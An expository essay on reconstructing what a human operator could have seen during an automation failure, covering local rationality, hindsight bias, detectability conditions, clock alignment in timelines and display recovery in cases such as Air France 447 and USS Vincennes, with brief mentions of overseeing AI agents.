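# Reconstructing what an operator could have seen, to test whether a failure was detectable

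## Why investigators ask what the operator could have seen

When an automated system fails under human supervision, investigators want to know why the operator, such as a pilot using autopilot or an engineer in a power station control room, did not catch the failure. Very often the answer is that the warning was there and the operator failed to notice it. Investigators can test that answer by reconstructing what the operator could have seen. They work out, moment by moment, what the displays showed, where the operator looked, what the operator had reason to expect and how much time remained to act. The method belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and developed mainly around aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It applies equally to someone overseeing an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command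 line.

Showing that an operator failed to notice a problem does not show that the operator could have noticed it. The second claim needs different evidence because it concerns something that did not happen, and it depends on the displays, the workload and the time available as much as on the person. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1991 incident in which an airliner's crew did not notice that the wing was on fire, and could not have, because nothing in the cockpit indicated a fire. The heavy aircraft was climbing at night in poor weather when warning messages began to fill the screens, 54 in all, many of them in conflict. The crew turned back, worked through more than twenty emergency checklists, suspected an engine that was in fact running normally, and landed safely. They learned of the fire from air traffic control as the aircraft rolled down the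 runway.

Anyone who knows about the fire can reread the messages and interpret them better than the crew did. The first was an overheat warning for an engine housing, and a warning of a leak in a hot-air duct soon followed. Both now look like signs of fire. It is much less clear whether four pilots with some fifty other messages to sort out could have seen them that way at the time.

### Local rationality

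The method is based on local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time. Wartime research helped lead to this principle. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist who joined the US Army Air Force in 1942, studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusually high number of crash landings. Pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps, because the two switches were identical and sat side by side. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear switch and a wedge on the flap switch. The error almost disappeared, which suggests that carelessness had not caused it.

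Herbert Simon argued in 1957 that the mind's capacity is very small compared with the problems it has to solve, so people cannot weigh every option and every piece of evidence and instead settle for methods that work well enough. He called this bounded rationality. In 1982 Allen Newell added the principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. Woods and colleagues combined the two ideas into what they called "local" rationality, because it takes the position of the person in the situation as its reference point. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook distinguish it from agreement with "external, global standards such as models, policies or procedures". They sort the limits on a person's view into the knowledge that comes to mind in the circumstances, the mindset that directs attention, and the goals that compete.

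In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) turned the idea into a working rule that investigators should ask why an assessment or action made sense at the time, rather than where people went wrong. He gives a five-step procedure for answering that question. In *The 'new view' of human error*, Le Coze (2022) traces this approach from the engineering psychology of Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods in the 1980s and 1990s to Dekker's popular "new view" of error.

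Woods and Cook discuss a crash at Dryden, Ontario, that illustrates what the rule can reveal. A captain took off in freezing rain with ice on the wings, and at first he seemed to have recklessly ignored an obvious threat. The inquiry then reconstructed the situation the captain had faced. The airline had overruled his plan for a direct flight and ordered a refuelling stop at Dryden. The aircraft's auxiliary power unit was out of order and the airport had no equipment to restart a jet engine, so an engine had to keep running. Safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. Staying on the ground meant stranding a full load of passengers, which would have hurt the airline and perhaps the captain. The take-off was still unsafe, but recklessness no longer explains it.

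Local rationality is a claim about how behaviour looked to the person at the time. It does not imply that the person was right or settle whether they are accountable, and Woods and colleagues say that some actions remain clearly erroneous. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* uses the case of Harold Shipman, the English doctor who murdered patients under cover of ordinary practice, to argue that malevolent intent can look locally rational too, so investigators must examine intent rather than assume it was good.

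### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Investigators need a rule of this kind because they already know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups read something false.

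Students who had read that the British won put the probability of a British victory at 57.2 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent among students who were told no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The pattern held whether or not the report was true.

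Two follow-up experiments come closer to an investigator's job. In one, Fischhoff had new students read an outcome and then answer as they would have without it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points too likely. In the other, students had to guess how people who did not know the outcome had answered, which is roughly what an investigator does when judging an operator. Their ratings were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original effect.

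Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One detail was that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who weren't told an outcome rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.78. In the same way, an overheat message looks like an obvious sign of fire once people know there was a fire. Fischhoff recalls in a later note, *Hindsight bias*, that a major influence on the work was Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, where critics blamed a naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise.

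The individual numbers are somewhat uncertain because each group had only about twenty students. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The case for the bias does not depend on the 1975 paper, though. In *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers on it, in settings including medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

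Fischhoff also raises a better objection, that learning how something ended can teach a person something true about how likely it was. An investigator may well understand the system better because of the accident, but the operator did not have that knowledge. To judge what the operator could have noticed, the investigator has to set aside what they legitimately learned from the outcome, as well as hindsight bias.

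Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Woods and Cook cite a 1991 study in which anaesthetists rated identical care as substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. After an accident, the two biases reinforce each other, because hindsight bias makes the missed signal look obvious and outcome bias makes missing it look negligent. According to Woods and Cook, warning judges about the biases does not eliminate either one, so an investigator who merely tries to be fair will probably still get it wrong.

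### Complacency

After accidents involving automation, operators accused of negligence are usually called complacent, meaning that they checked the automated system less often than its behaviour warranted. A missed signal doesn't show how often the operator checked or how often the system needed checking. An operator who looks once a minute at the gauge of a tank that takes an hour to fill is checking often enough, but can easily miss a warning that flickers for ten seconds between looks. An operator who hardly ever looks may happen to glance up at the right second. Without some standard for how often to check, calling an operator complacent only means that the operator missed something. Researchers can calculate how often a source of information should be checked from how quickly it changes and how serious the consequences of a miss would be.

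Woods and Cook explain why reviewers blame operators for not trying. Many accident reports state that all the relevant data were physically available. If the operator did not use those data, and the reviewer cannot see what else was competing for the operator's attention, a lack of effort is about the only explanation left. When AT&T's Thomas Street facility in New York suffered an outage in 1991, an executive of a rival company said on television that staff had ignored their alarms and that "it has to do with common sense and attention to detail". Woods and colleagues call the alarms partly a red herring and cite a detailed examination that found failures in how the company organised and managed the facility.

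### Six conditions for catching a failure

Dekker distinguishes available data from observable data. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet turned left towards the mountains near Cali, Colombia, and crashed. Boeing later listed the indications of that turn: a curved path on the map display, a displaced course needle, about 16 degrees of bank, and moving heading indicators. Dekker objects that such a list covers what was physically there but not what a crew with several other tasks could take in. The list also leaves open whether two of the indications were in front of the pilots at all, because Boeing qualified the map display with "if selected" and wrote that the crew "may have tuned" a certain radio beacon.

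Information can be available to an operator but not observable for several reasons, and it helps to check them one at a time. The six detectability conditions below are one convenient way to divide them up. A cue here is displayed information that could have alerted the operator to a problem. Suppose a traveller is waiting in a large station for the 10:00 train. The railway moves the train from platform 4 to platform 14, and the traveller goes to platform 4 and misses it.

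1. Presented. A display showed the cue, which is not the same as a computer storing it. The railway's system had the new platform at 9:40, but the departure board in the hall did not change until 9:48.
2. Within reach. The person could get at the cue from where they were, with the screens and permissions they had. The board is visible from the benches and not from the café.
3. Distinguishable. The cue stood out enough for someone to tell it from its surroundings. Here a 4 became a 14 on one line out of thirty, in the same colour as before, and nobody announced it.
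4. Looked at. The person's eyes or attention went to the cue while it was there.
5. Understood. The person knew what the cue meant and could bring that knowledge to mind at that moment. The board lists trains by their last stop, and the traveller is getting off halfway.
6. In time to act on. Enough time remained to take in the cue, decide and do something. Platform 14 is six minutes' walk away, so a look at the board after 9:54 would not have helped.

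Investigators tend to allow too little time for the operator's decision. After US Airways Flight 1549 came down on the Hudson River in 2009, pilots in simulators could return to LaGuardia only if they turned back at once. Psych Safety notes that the simulated aircraft crashed when the test allowed a realistic 35 seconds to decide.

An investigator's conclusion depends on which condition failed. If the departure board never changed, the finding is "never displayed", and the traveller's habits are irrelevant. The same finding applies to the burning airliner, but only with respect to a direct fire warning. If the board changed but nobody could have picked out the new number among thirty lines, the fault lies in the display, as it did with Chapanis's switches. If the traveller saw the 14 but thought it was for another train, that suggests a problem with labelling or with what passengers know.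 "The traveller failed to notice" could describe any of these cases, but they need quite different repairs.

When people say "complacent", they mean that someone failed to look, but judging that failure also requires knowing how often people normally look. The useful window in the station ran from 9:48 to 9:54. If waiting passengers normally glance at the board every five minutes, ordinary checking would have caught the change, and the finding for a traveller on the benches who did not look up in that window is "detectable under normal checking, and missed". If passengers normally look every quarter of an hour, the same traveller did nothing unusual.

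Woods and colleagues ask anyone who calls an action erroneous to state the standard for what counts as normal. Written procedures are a poor standard. Woods and colleagues describe a simulator study in which a faulty fuel gauge concealed an underfilled tank, and crews who followed the standard fuel procedure later lost an engine. One flight engineer, uneasy about the gauge, departed from the procedure and avoided the problem. A fairer standard is what comparable people do in the same position without knowing the outcome.

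### The objection that the principle excuses everyone

Dekker writes that what people do makes sense to them because "otherwise they would not do it". No evidence could show this principle to be false, because it fits any behaviour. An investigation can still find against someone, though, because specific explanations based on the principle can be tested. *One Rationality to Rule them All*, an essay on rational choice theory, concedes that the general assumption of rationality is unfalsifiable, but points out that each explanation built on it can be tested if the constraints it names are observable. In an accident investigation, the claim that the crew acted sensibly by their own lights is untestable, but a recording may disprove the claim that they did not react because the map display was set to another page.

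Local rationality explains why an operator acted as they did, while the detectability conditions are used to judge whether the operator could have caught the failure. The principle therefore does not excuse everyone. The judgment can go against an operator if the cue was on the screen, within reach and easy to pick out, the operator knew what it meant, there was time to act, and normal checking would have found it. Dekker would be wary of the words "could have", and warns that listing what people could have done does not explain why they did what they did. He is right, which is a good reason to keep explanation and judgment separate. The traveller on the bench did not look up because they were reading and had no reason to expect a change of platform. That explanation does not change the finding that the board showed the new platform for six minutes, during which a glance would have been enough.

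## Building a timeline from logs and recordings

The finding about the traveller on the station bench depends on clock times. The board changed at 9:48, and after 9:54 it was too late to reach the train. If the clock that timestamped the change ran six minutes slow, the board changed at 9:54 and the traveller had no useful warning. After a real accident, the times come from several machines whose clocks differ. Some of the most important moments, such as when a message appeared on a screen, may not be recorded. Investigators must build a timeline and work out how accurate it is before they can test anyone's conduct against it.

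### Dekker's five steps

Dekker illustrates his five-step procedure in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002) with an invented flight. Air traffic control asks a crew to climb faster. A pilot says "Let's go Vertical Speed", meaning an autopilot mode that holds a chosen rate of climb. The autopilot then switches to altitude hold, which levels the aircraft off. Somebody in the cockpit asks "What happened?" and somebody else answers "I don't know".

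The investigator first lists the events in the language of the people who do the work. The list can include "Autopilot changed to altitude hold" but not "Crew lost awareness of the mode", which is a theory about the crew. Dekker would exclude even mild terms like "diagnosis" and "decision making", which sound like findings but cover a great deal of behaviour. The list should include what people did and said, any sign that they had changed their minds, and changes in the machine, including automatic ones. If no record of an action survives, a change in the machine may show that somebody took it.

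Next, the investigator divides the sequence of events into episodes that are meaningful in the operator's work, such as taxiing to the runway or approaching to land. It is hard to decide where the first episode should begin. Inquiries often start by default where the evidence starts, such as at the beginning of the cockpit voice recording. Dekker advises starting with an action or assessment close to the accident that set the rest in motion, and explaining the choice. Someone can always point to an earlier event. If the inquiry starts with a pilot accepting a change of runway, a critic can ask why the controller had so many aircraft converging on the airport. The choice matters for detectability because the analysis leaves out any cue that appeared before the starting point.

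For each episode, the investigator then follows the important values over time, such as speed, altitude and autopilot mode, and notes whether each one reached the crew through a dial, a sound or a small label on a panel. This step establishes only what information was available in the cockpit.

The fourth step, which takes the most work, is to establish how the crew interpreted this information by identifying their goals, knowledge and focus of attention. To find the goals, Dekker suggests asking what is normal at that stage of the flight, what inputs the crew had just made, and what their colleagues were doing, since people who share a job tend to divide it in predictable ways. Knowledge is harder to establish because a pilot may have learned something in a classroom and still not think of it in the cockpit. Dekker calls this inert knowledge. The crew in the example seldom used the vertical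 speed mode, so what they had learned about it did not come to mind. Goals and knowledge together direct attention, although something loud or sudden will attract it regardless.

The investigator describes the episode in general terms only in the last step, so that others can compare it with different accidents. The invented flight becomes a case of poor feedback about the autopilot's mode, combined with a crew unfamiliar with that mode in practice. Every general term must be traceable to particular evidence. Investigators sometimes quote a pilot's question about where the aircraft is heading as proof of "loss of situation awareness". The *Field Guide* accepts this only if the definition of the term makes such questions a criterion. Otherwise, either the concept is too vague to use or the evidence does not fit it.

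### Checking traces against one another

Dekker's steps build on process tracing, a method that David Woods described in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993). The investigator follows the state of the machine and the operator's understanding of it side by side, and looks for the places where they diverge. A trace is any record that an event leaves behind, and no single trace covers both. Woods lists seven kinds of evidence to combine:

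- direct observation of the person
- the order in which the person called up information
- the actions they took on the machine
- recordings of how the machine behaved
- what team members said to each other
- what the person reports afterwards
- comments from other people who know the work

Suppose that on the invented flight the data recorder shows the climb stopping, and eleven seconds later the voice recorder picks up "What happened?" Neither recorder measures the crew's awareness of the problem, but if their clocks agree, the two recordings together show that somebody had noticed it within eleven seconds.

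Many recorders do not store the data an investigator of automation needs. When Dekker wrote the *Field Guide*, the flight recorders on many automated airliners did not store what the pilots had selected on the autopilot panel or what was on their map displays. Without that data, a pilot's remark that something "shows that it's to the left" may be the best surviving evidence of what a screen showed.

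After an airliner hit Mont Sainte-Odile near Strasbourg, investigators had to infer the autopilot modes because the recorder had not stored them, as Ladkin and Loer recount in *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*. The recording did show a rapid descent starting exactly where the final approach starts, and the figure for the descent rate almost matched the figure for the descent angle that the crew needed. An unlabelled switch changed the autopilot between rate and angle. The crew probably entered an angle while the autopilot was set to descent rate. This explanation fits the recording very well, but it is still a presumption.

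New evidence can complete a reconstruction or overturn it. The recorder from the Cali crash showed a left turn lasting 90 seconds, which nobody could explain until investigators decoded the memory of an undamaged flight computer some months later. The rest of the account didn't change. After a Lauda Air jet crashed in Thailand, the voice recorder suggested that reverse thrust, which is used to brake on landing, had come on in the air. A safety interlock should have made that impossible, but investigators later found a way it could fail, which made reverse thrust the likely explanation.

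Woods accepts that any reconstruction is a "fictional story". Investigators gain confidence in it when it accounts for all the known facts and leaves no anomalies. But two different stories can both pass that test, especially when records are sparse. The order of events can sometimes rule one out, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Ladkin and Loer build this rule into their method as a formal check on every causal claim, but the check helps only if the timeline has the order right.

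### Aligning the clocks

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Within a month, the U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force published a list of events, *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003). Equipment on the grid had timestamped each event to the nearest second or better, but some timestamps were wrong because computers were backlogged or clocks had not been calibrated to the national time standard. The investigators identified the events with accurate timestamps and built the timeline from those, checking the other events against several sources.

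These faults need different corrections. A badly set clock shifts every stamp from one machine by roughly the same amount, so the order of events within that machine's log doesn't change. A backlog delays each record by a different amount, depending on how busy the computer was. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion-detection software handles time, distinguishes event time, when something happened according to the sensor's clock, from observation time, when the record reached the system that analyses it. A late record may still carry the right event time, but if its only stamp was applied on arrival, the investigator has to allow for an unknown delay.

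To measure a clock's error, investigators look for an anchor, an event whose time they know independently. If a power dip at 13:50:00 appears in a server's log at 13:50:08, the server's clock was 8 seconds fast at that moment. Because clocks drift, testing the clock a week later does not establish its error at the time of the accident. A second anchor, after the accident, is therefore also useful. Large errors are common. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study in which only about 74 per cent of about 8,000 web servers were within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

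Even corrected timestamps contain some error, which can leave the order of events uncertain. Suppose one clock stamps event A at time *a* and is accurate to within *d* seconds, while another stamps event B at a later time *b* and is accurate to within *e* seconds. A may have happened as late as *a* + *d*, and B as early as *b* − *e*. An investigator can be sure from the stamps that A came first only if *b* − *a* is greater than *d* + *e*. If both clocks are accurate to within 10 seconds, for example, and their stamps for the two events are 15 seconds apart, the investigator cannot tell from the stamps which event came first.

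How often a system stores each value also matters. A voice recording is continuous, an event log gains a line only when something changes, and many recorders store a value at fixed intervals. If a recorder stores a value every four seconds, a change between two stored values could have happened at any point in those four seconds. The recorder could also miss a two-second warning entirely, so the warning's absence from the recording does not prove that it never appeared.

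An event appears on the operator's screen only after a delay, which builds up as the sensor takes a reading, the network carries it, a computer processes it, and the screen refreshes. An investigator can estimate a range for the total delay by adding up the shortest possible delays at each stage, then the longest, or can measure it by triggering a test alarm on the same equipment and filming the screen beside an accurate clock. A test done in quiet conditions will probably give too short a delay, because computers tend to fall behind when many things go wrong at once, as some did in the 2003 blackout.

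An invented example shows how these corrections combine. A server in a control room logs an alarm at 14:03:10. Its clock is 8 seconds fast, give or take 1 second. The operator's screen refreshes every 5 seconds, and other delays are negligible. The operator presses an "acknowledge" button at 14:03:05, according to an accurate clock.

Subtracting 8 seconds from the server's time puts the alarm at 14:03:02, give or take 1 second. The operator therefore seems to have responded to it within two to four seconds. The raw stamps put the button press five seconds before the alarm, which would have meant that the operator was responding to something else.

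That conclusion is also premature, because the operator could not respond to the alarm until it appeared on the screen. The screen next refreshed between 0 and 5 seconds after the server logged the alarm, so the alarm appeared between 14:03:01 and 14:03:08. The press at 14:03:05 falls inside that range, so we cannot tell from the times which came first. If every clock error and every refresh delay within those limits is equally likely, there is a 60 per cent chance that the alarm appeared before the press, which is too weak to support a finding either way.

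More evidence might settle whether the alarm appeared before the press. If a log timed by the accurate clock has refreshes at 14:02:59, 14:03:04 and 14:03:09, the alarm appeared at 14:03:04, one second before the press. But one second is hardly enough to read it, and the operator may have been reacting to something already on the screen.

The way the software works might show whether the alarm or the button press came first, even without a clock. If operators can acknowledge only alarms that are already on the screen, and the record of the press names this alarm, then the alarm must have appeared first. Heinzl and Nissl call this causal order, and give the example of a computer process that can't do anything until another process starts it. Causal order doesn't help if the button silences whatever is sounding.

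### Drawing what happened beside what was displayed

In the server example the most important time is the one that nobody recorded.

| Event | Recorded time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs the alarm | 14:03:10 | 14:03:01 to 14:03:03 |
| Alarm appears on the screen | none | 14:03:01 to 14:03:08 |
| Operator presses the button | 14:03:05 | 14:03:05 |

Accident reports often give detailed times for when events happened but leave readers to guess when operators could have seen them. Investigators of the 2003 blackout reconstructed the state of the grid at 15:05, just before a major power line failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, they spent thousands of hours adjusting a computer model until its voltages and power flows matched recordings at more than 1,500 locations. They then used the model to test more than 800 possible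 failures and found that the grid could still have withstood any one of them. This is an impressive way to fill gaps between recordings, but it does not establish what was on any operator's screen at 15:05.

An AI agent's activity log, the stored record of its inputs, outputs and tool calls, also dates a command to when the agent ran it, which may be long before anyone could read about it.

Drawing the timeline as separate rows along one time axis keeps apart what the system did, what each screen showed, and what people said and did. The *Field Guide* adds a row for the tasks each person was working on. A bar covering the whole range shows an uncertain time more accurately than a dot in the middle. The screen row also needs to show when each message disappeared, since another window may have covered an alarm after only three seconds. Filling in that row is often the hardest part and may require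 screenshots, software settings or a working copy of the interface.

The timeline's axis should be to scale. In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Dekker criticizes timelines that give "a mere order of what came before what", because workload, distraction and mounting trouble all depend on how close together things happened. In the task force's 2003 list of events, the first nine numbered entries cover four hours, from 12:05 to 16:06. The next 26 cover three minutes, and one of those entries stands for twenty generators. The entries from the slow afternoon and the final collapse look much alike on the page, but an operator had a far better chance of catching a missed change in the first group than in the second. The process largely sets the pace in this kind of work, as Dekker points out in *Build a Timeline*, so an operator cannot delay the next event.

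### How hindsight influences the selection

Someone still has to choose what goes on the chart, and an investigator who knows the outcome tends to choose whatever leads up to it. Dekker's main example is the official report on the Cali crash, which attributed several of the crew's errors to haste. The report quoted the captain asking, at 21:26:01, to keep the speed up in the descent. It joined this to a four-second exchange more than ten minutes later, at 21:36:38, when the pilots agreed to use a different runway and the first officer said "we'll have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the pilots had separate reasons for each remark when they made it, and that the investigators used their theory of "hurry" to find the evidence for it.

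He somewhat overstates the case. The remark about scrambling is good evidence, even without the earlier one, that the crew was under time pressure when they accepted the runway. It does not show that they were rushed throughout the descent. To test that, an investigator would have to go through everything the crew said and did between the two remarks, and count the unhurried stretches as well as the hurried ones.

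Another way of selecting is to compare what people did with a rule that someone looked up after the accident. The *Field Guide* describes a VIP jet whose faulty pitch control caused violent oscillations during a descent, killing seven passengers who were not wearing seat belts. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had dismissed the relevant warning light as a false alarm and had not followed the recommended procedure of switching on the seat-belt sign at the start of the descent. But the aircraft had been flying with the fault for a long time, reportedly with the light on for four months, and no checklist covered that warning. The seat-belt rule stands out only because the aircraft happened to go out of control while descending. Passengers on other flights have died in similar upsets at cruising altitude, where the rule would not have applied.

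People depart from written procedures all the time without having accidents. Air traffic controllers and customs officers can even protest without going on strike by following every rule, which brings their system to a halt. A departure from procedure is informative when the investigator can show that it was unusual, which requires records from ordinary days. Similarly, it is hard to judge how noticeable the indications on Boeing's Cali list were without knowing how often crews overlook them on uneventful flights.

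A timeline can also show decisions that nobody made. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote that a USAir jet which crashed at Charlotte in 1994 could have come through the windshear if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a particular level of thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. Each of these conditions adds a decision point to the timeline. According to Dekker, crews who "decided" to continue had often just carried on, because nothing they noticed seemed to call for a decision.

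He recommends leaving each fragment in its place among surrounding events, holding back psychological labels until the end, and documenting the path from evidence to conclusion. *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* lists "leaving a trace" as a separate step. These measures work well against the fault he found in the Cali report. When the ten minutes of cockpit conversation between the two remarks are written out, any reader can see how large an inference the word "hurry" requires.

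They do less to prevent selection at an earlier stage, and parts of Dekker's own advice encourage it. The *Field Guide* counts a point as an event if, in hindsight, people could have changed the course of things there. It also suggests choosing which values to plot according to how the accident ended, such as airspeed if it ended with a stall warning, or brake pressure if the aircraft left the runway. The resulting chart makes the crucial value easy to spot by giving it its own row, although in the cockpit it was one reading among many. A fairer chart would include the values crews normally watch at that stage of flight and whatever else they had to attend to.

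Dekker's paper reports no experiment comparing investigators who follow the steps with those who don't, so it doesn't show how much hindsight bias the steps remove. Fischhoff's students tried to answer as though they did not know the outcome and largely failed, which suggests that even a careful method needs an outside check. In his chapter for Klein's volume, Woods proposes showing the evidence available at one moment to practitioners who have not been through the incident, and asking whether they would seriously consider doing what the operator did.

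James Reason, a psychologist known for his work on human error, raised a more basic objection. Dekker recalls in the *Epilogue* to the third edition that Reason accused him of "trying to crawl into the skull of a dead man". The objection is strongest against the fourth step, when nobody who was there is left to ask. Woods answers that someone who knows the work can usually narrow what a person was trying to do to one or a few plausible readings. That is reasonable for routine tasks but less so for the confused minutes before an accident, when the operators themselves may not have been sure what they were trying to do.

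Whether a failure was detectable depends in large part on facts about machines rather than on what the operator was thinking. An investigator can often establish, to within a few seconds, when an alarm reached the screen, how long it stayed there and how much time was left to act.

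## Recovering what the displays showed

The screen row of a timeline needs a display state for each moment, meaning what a screen or instrument showed. To recover it, investigators can play back a recording of the display, if anyone made one, regenerate the picture by running stored data through the software that drew it, or infer from design documents what the instrument must have shown in the conditions at the time. Most investigations combine these methods, and a good report makes clear which parts came from which method, because the methods fail in different ways.

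### Recording, regenerating and inferring

Ships provide some of the best direct recordings. International rules require passenger ships and large cargo ships to carry a voyage data recorder, which stores sound from the bridge, the ship's position and speed, and images of the radar screen. Newer models also store images of the electronic chart. The recorder typically saves one radar image every 15 seconds, so a 10-second alert that appears at a random moment has a one in three chance of falling between two images. The recorder usually doesn't capture the small screens on other bridge instruments.

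Some air traffic control centres record the picture sent to each controller's screen, so investigators can see which aircraft labels overlapped and how far the controller had zoomed in. Because the recording captures the signal going into the screen, it would not show whether the sun was shining on the glass, or whether the controller had turned the brightness down or stuck a note over one corner. A camera filming an instrument panel would catch some of these problems, but it may blur small characters, and somebody's arm may block its view without blocking the operator's.

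Investigators can regenerate a display if the system stored its data, even if nobody recorded the screen. They need the software version running at the time, because designers often change colours, thresholds and layouts after an accident. Suppose a control room's software listed a pump failure in white among forty other lines, and an update now puts it at the top in red. If investigators replay the old data on the new version, the failure will look impossible to miss. They also need the operator's settings, such as the page selected, the zoom and any filters, which many systems don't store. The same gap arises when rebuilding an AI overseer's screen from an agent's activity log.

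The third method uses manuals, wiring diagrams and alarm logic to work out what a display would have shown. It is sometimes the only method available, as with old instruments that stored no data. It assumes that the equipment matched its documents and was working. It can miss a dead bulb, an undocumented modification or a message the operator had already cleared.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up. Within about a minute the aircraft was stalling, meaning its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither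 pilot mentioned it, and the aircraft never recovered.

Searchers took almost two years to find the flight recorders on the seabed. The data recorder stored about 1,300 parameters, but the rules required it to store what the left-hand pilot's displays showed, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The pilot flying was in the right-hand seat. Even the recorded left-hand airspeed needed careful reading, because the recorder switched to the right-hand airspeed whenever the left became invalid, without marking the change.

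BEA reconstructed the airspeed on the right-hand display from the flight data, maintenance messages the aircraft had transmitted, and fault messages from two recovered flight computers. The right-hand probe began to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05 and was permanently clear by 2:10:46 at the latest. It must have thawed at least once in between. BEA worked out two possible sequences, one with the probe frozen for the longest time the evidence allowed and one with it frozen for the shortest. It could not say which was more likely, so part of what the most important display showed is still unknown.

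The flight director was harder to reconstruct. It puts two green bars in the centre of the pilot's main display to show where to point the aircraft. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible, but not where they were. BEA recalculated their position from the system's mode and the rules for that mode. For most of the important period this gave a fairly narrow range of possible positions, but for two spells totalling 14 seconds BEA could establish only the upper limit.

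The results make the pilot's behaviour easier to understand. After disappearing and returning several times, the bars came back at 2:10:47, four seconds before the long stall warning began, and now directed him to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The display also has an arrow that predicts the airspeed ten seconds ahead. The measured speed jumped when the right-hand probe thawed, and BEA calculated that around the time of the warning the arrow would have shown the aircraft accelerating, perhaps strongly. The warning required the pilot to lower the nose, but the bars called for a slight climb and the arrow suggested that he was gaining speed. He later said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

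BEA also reconstructed the list of fault messages on the central screen, which had room for seven lines. It had to assume that nobody had cleared any of them. None of the messages indicated that the airspeed measurements disagreed, although the computers had detected the disagreement.

One part of the reconstruction could be checked against the cockpit voice recording. The flight computer displays the highest recommended cruising level, and Airbus simulated how that figure changed during the flight. BEA did not have one value that the crew had entered before take-off, so the simulation used the default. The simulated figure peaked at level 375, or about 37,500 feet, shortly after 1:50. At 1:52 on the recording, one of the pilots tells the captain that the figure has moved to "three seventy-five". This match does not validate the rest of the reconstruction, but a regenerated display that failed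 such a test would be very weak evidence of what the crew saw.

Knowing where the bars were does not show that the pilot followed them. BEA noted that the aircraft's nose stayed close to the position they indicated, on average slightly above it. It thought it likely that the bars influenced him, but says elsewhere in the report that it is not certain the crew followed them. BEA also considered that the pilots may never have picked out the stall warning, because another alarm was already sounding and they were very busy. If they did hear it, it is doubtful that they understood it, because other indications made it look false.

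### The rules on cockpit image recorders

BEA wrote that a view of the instrument panel would have confirmed what the crew had in front of them. It would also have shown whether they tried to re-engage the autopilot, which could not be determined from either recorder. BEA recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, require an image recorder covering the whole instrument panel on passenger flights. It complained that ten years of similar recommendations had brought no real progress. It also asked the European and American regulators to require recording of the flight information displayed on the right-hand side and the position of the flight director bars.

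ICAO has since adopted a narrow standard for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes whose manufacturer applied for type approval on or after 1 January 2023. These must record what the electronic displays show the crew and how the crew operate switches and selectors. The standard does not cover older types, even when the individual aircraft is new, so airlines will be flying aircraft without these recorders for decades. American accident investigators have been asking for cockpit image recorders since 2000, but the American aviation regulator did not require them over the next two decades.

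Pilots' unions object to cockpit cameras on grounds of privacy. Few people would accept being filmed throughout their working lives, and pilots have good reason to doubt that the recordings would stay confidential, since cockpit voice recordings have ended up in courtrooms and on television after accidents. Airlines might also use the images to discipline pilots. Because of these concerns, BEA recommended very strict rules on who may read the recordings when it recommended the recorder.

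The objection applies much more strongly to filming the pilots than to recording their displays. ICAO's specifications allow a camera's view to leave out a seated pilot's head and shoulders. A recorder can also store the display electronically, without a camera, although it would then miss glare and anything covering the screen. An electronic recording of the right-hand display on Air France 447 would have supplied nearly everything that BEA had to calculate about what the crew could have seen.

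### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had identified it as an F-14 fighter. In the half minute before the captain decided to fire, they told him it was descending towards the ship. In fact it was climbing along a normal commercial route.

Here the investigators had unusually good data, because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded on tape the position, speed and altitude of everything it tracked. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how a naval laboratory used the tapes to work out which buttons each operator had pressed and what information was available on each console. The investigators could then compare the tapes with what the crew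 remembered.

| Operator | What he recalled | What the system held |
|---|---|---|
| Air controller | 7,700 feet when 15 miles away | 11,000 feet |
| Air tracker | 7,800 feet when 10 miles away | 12,950 feet |
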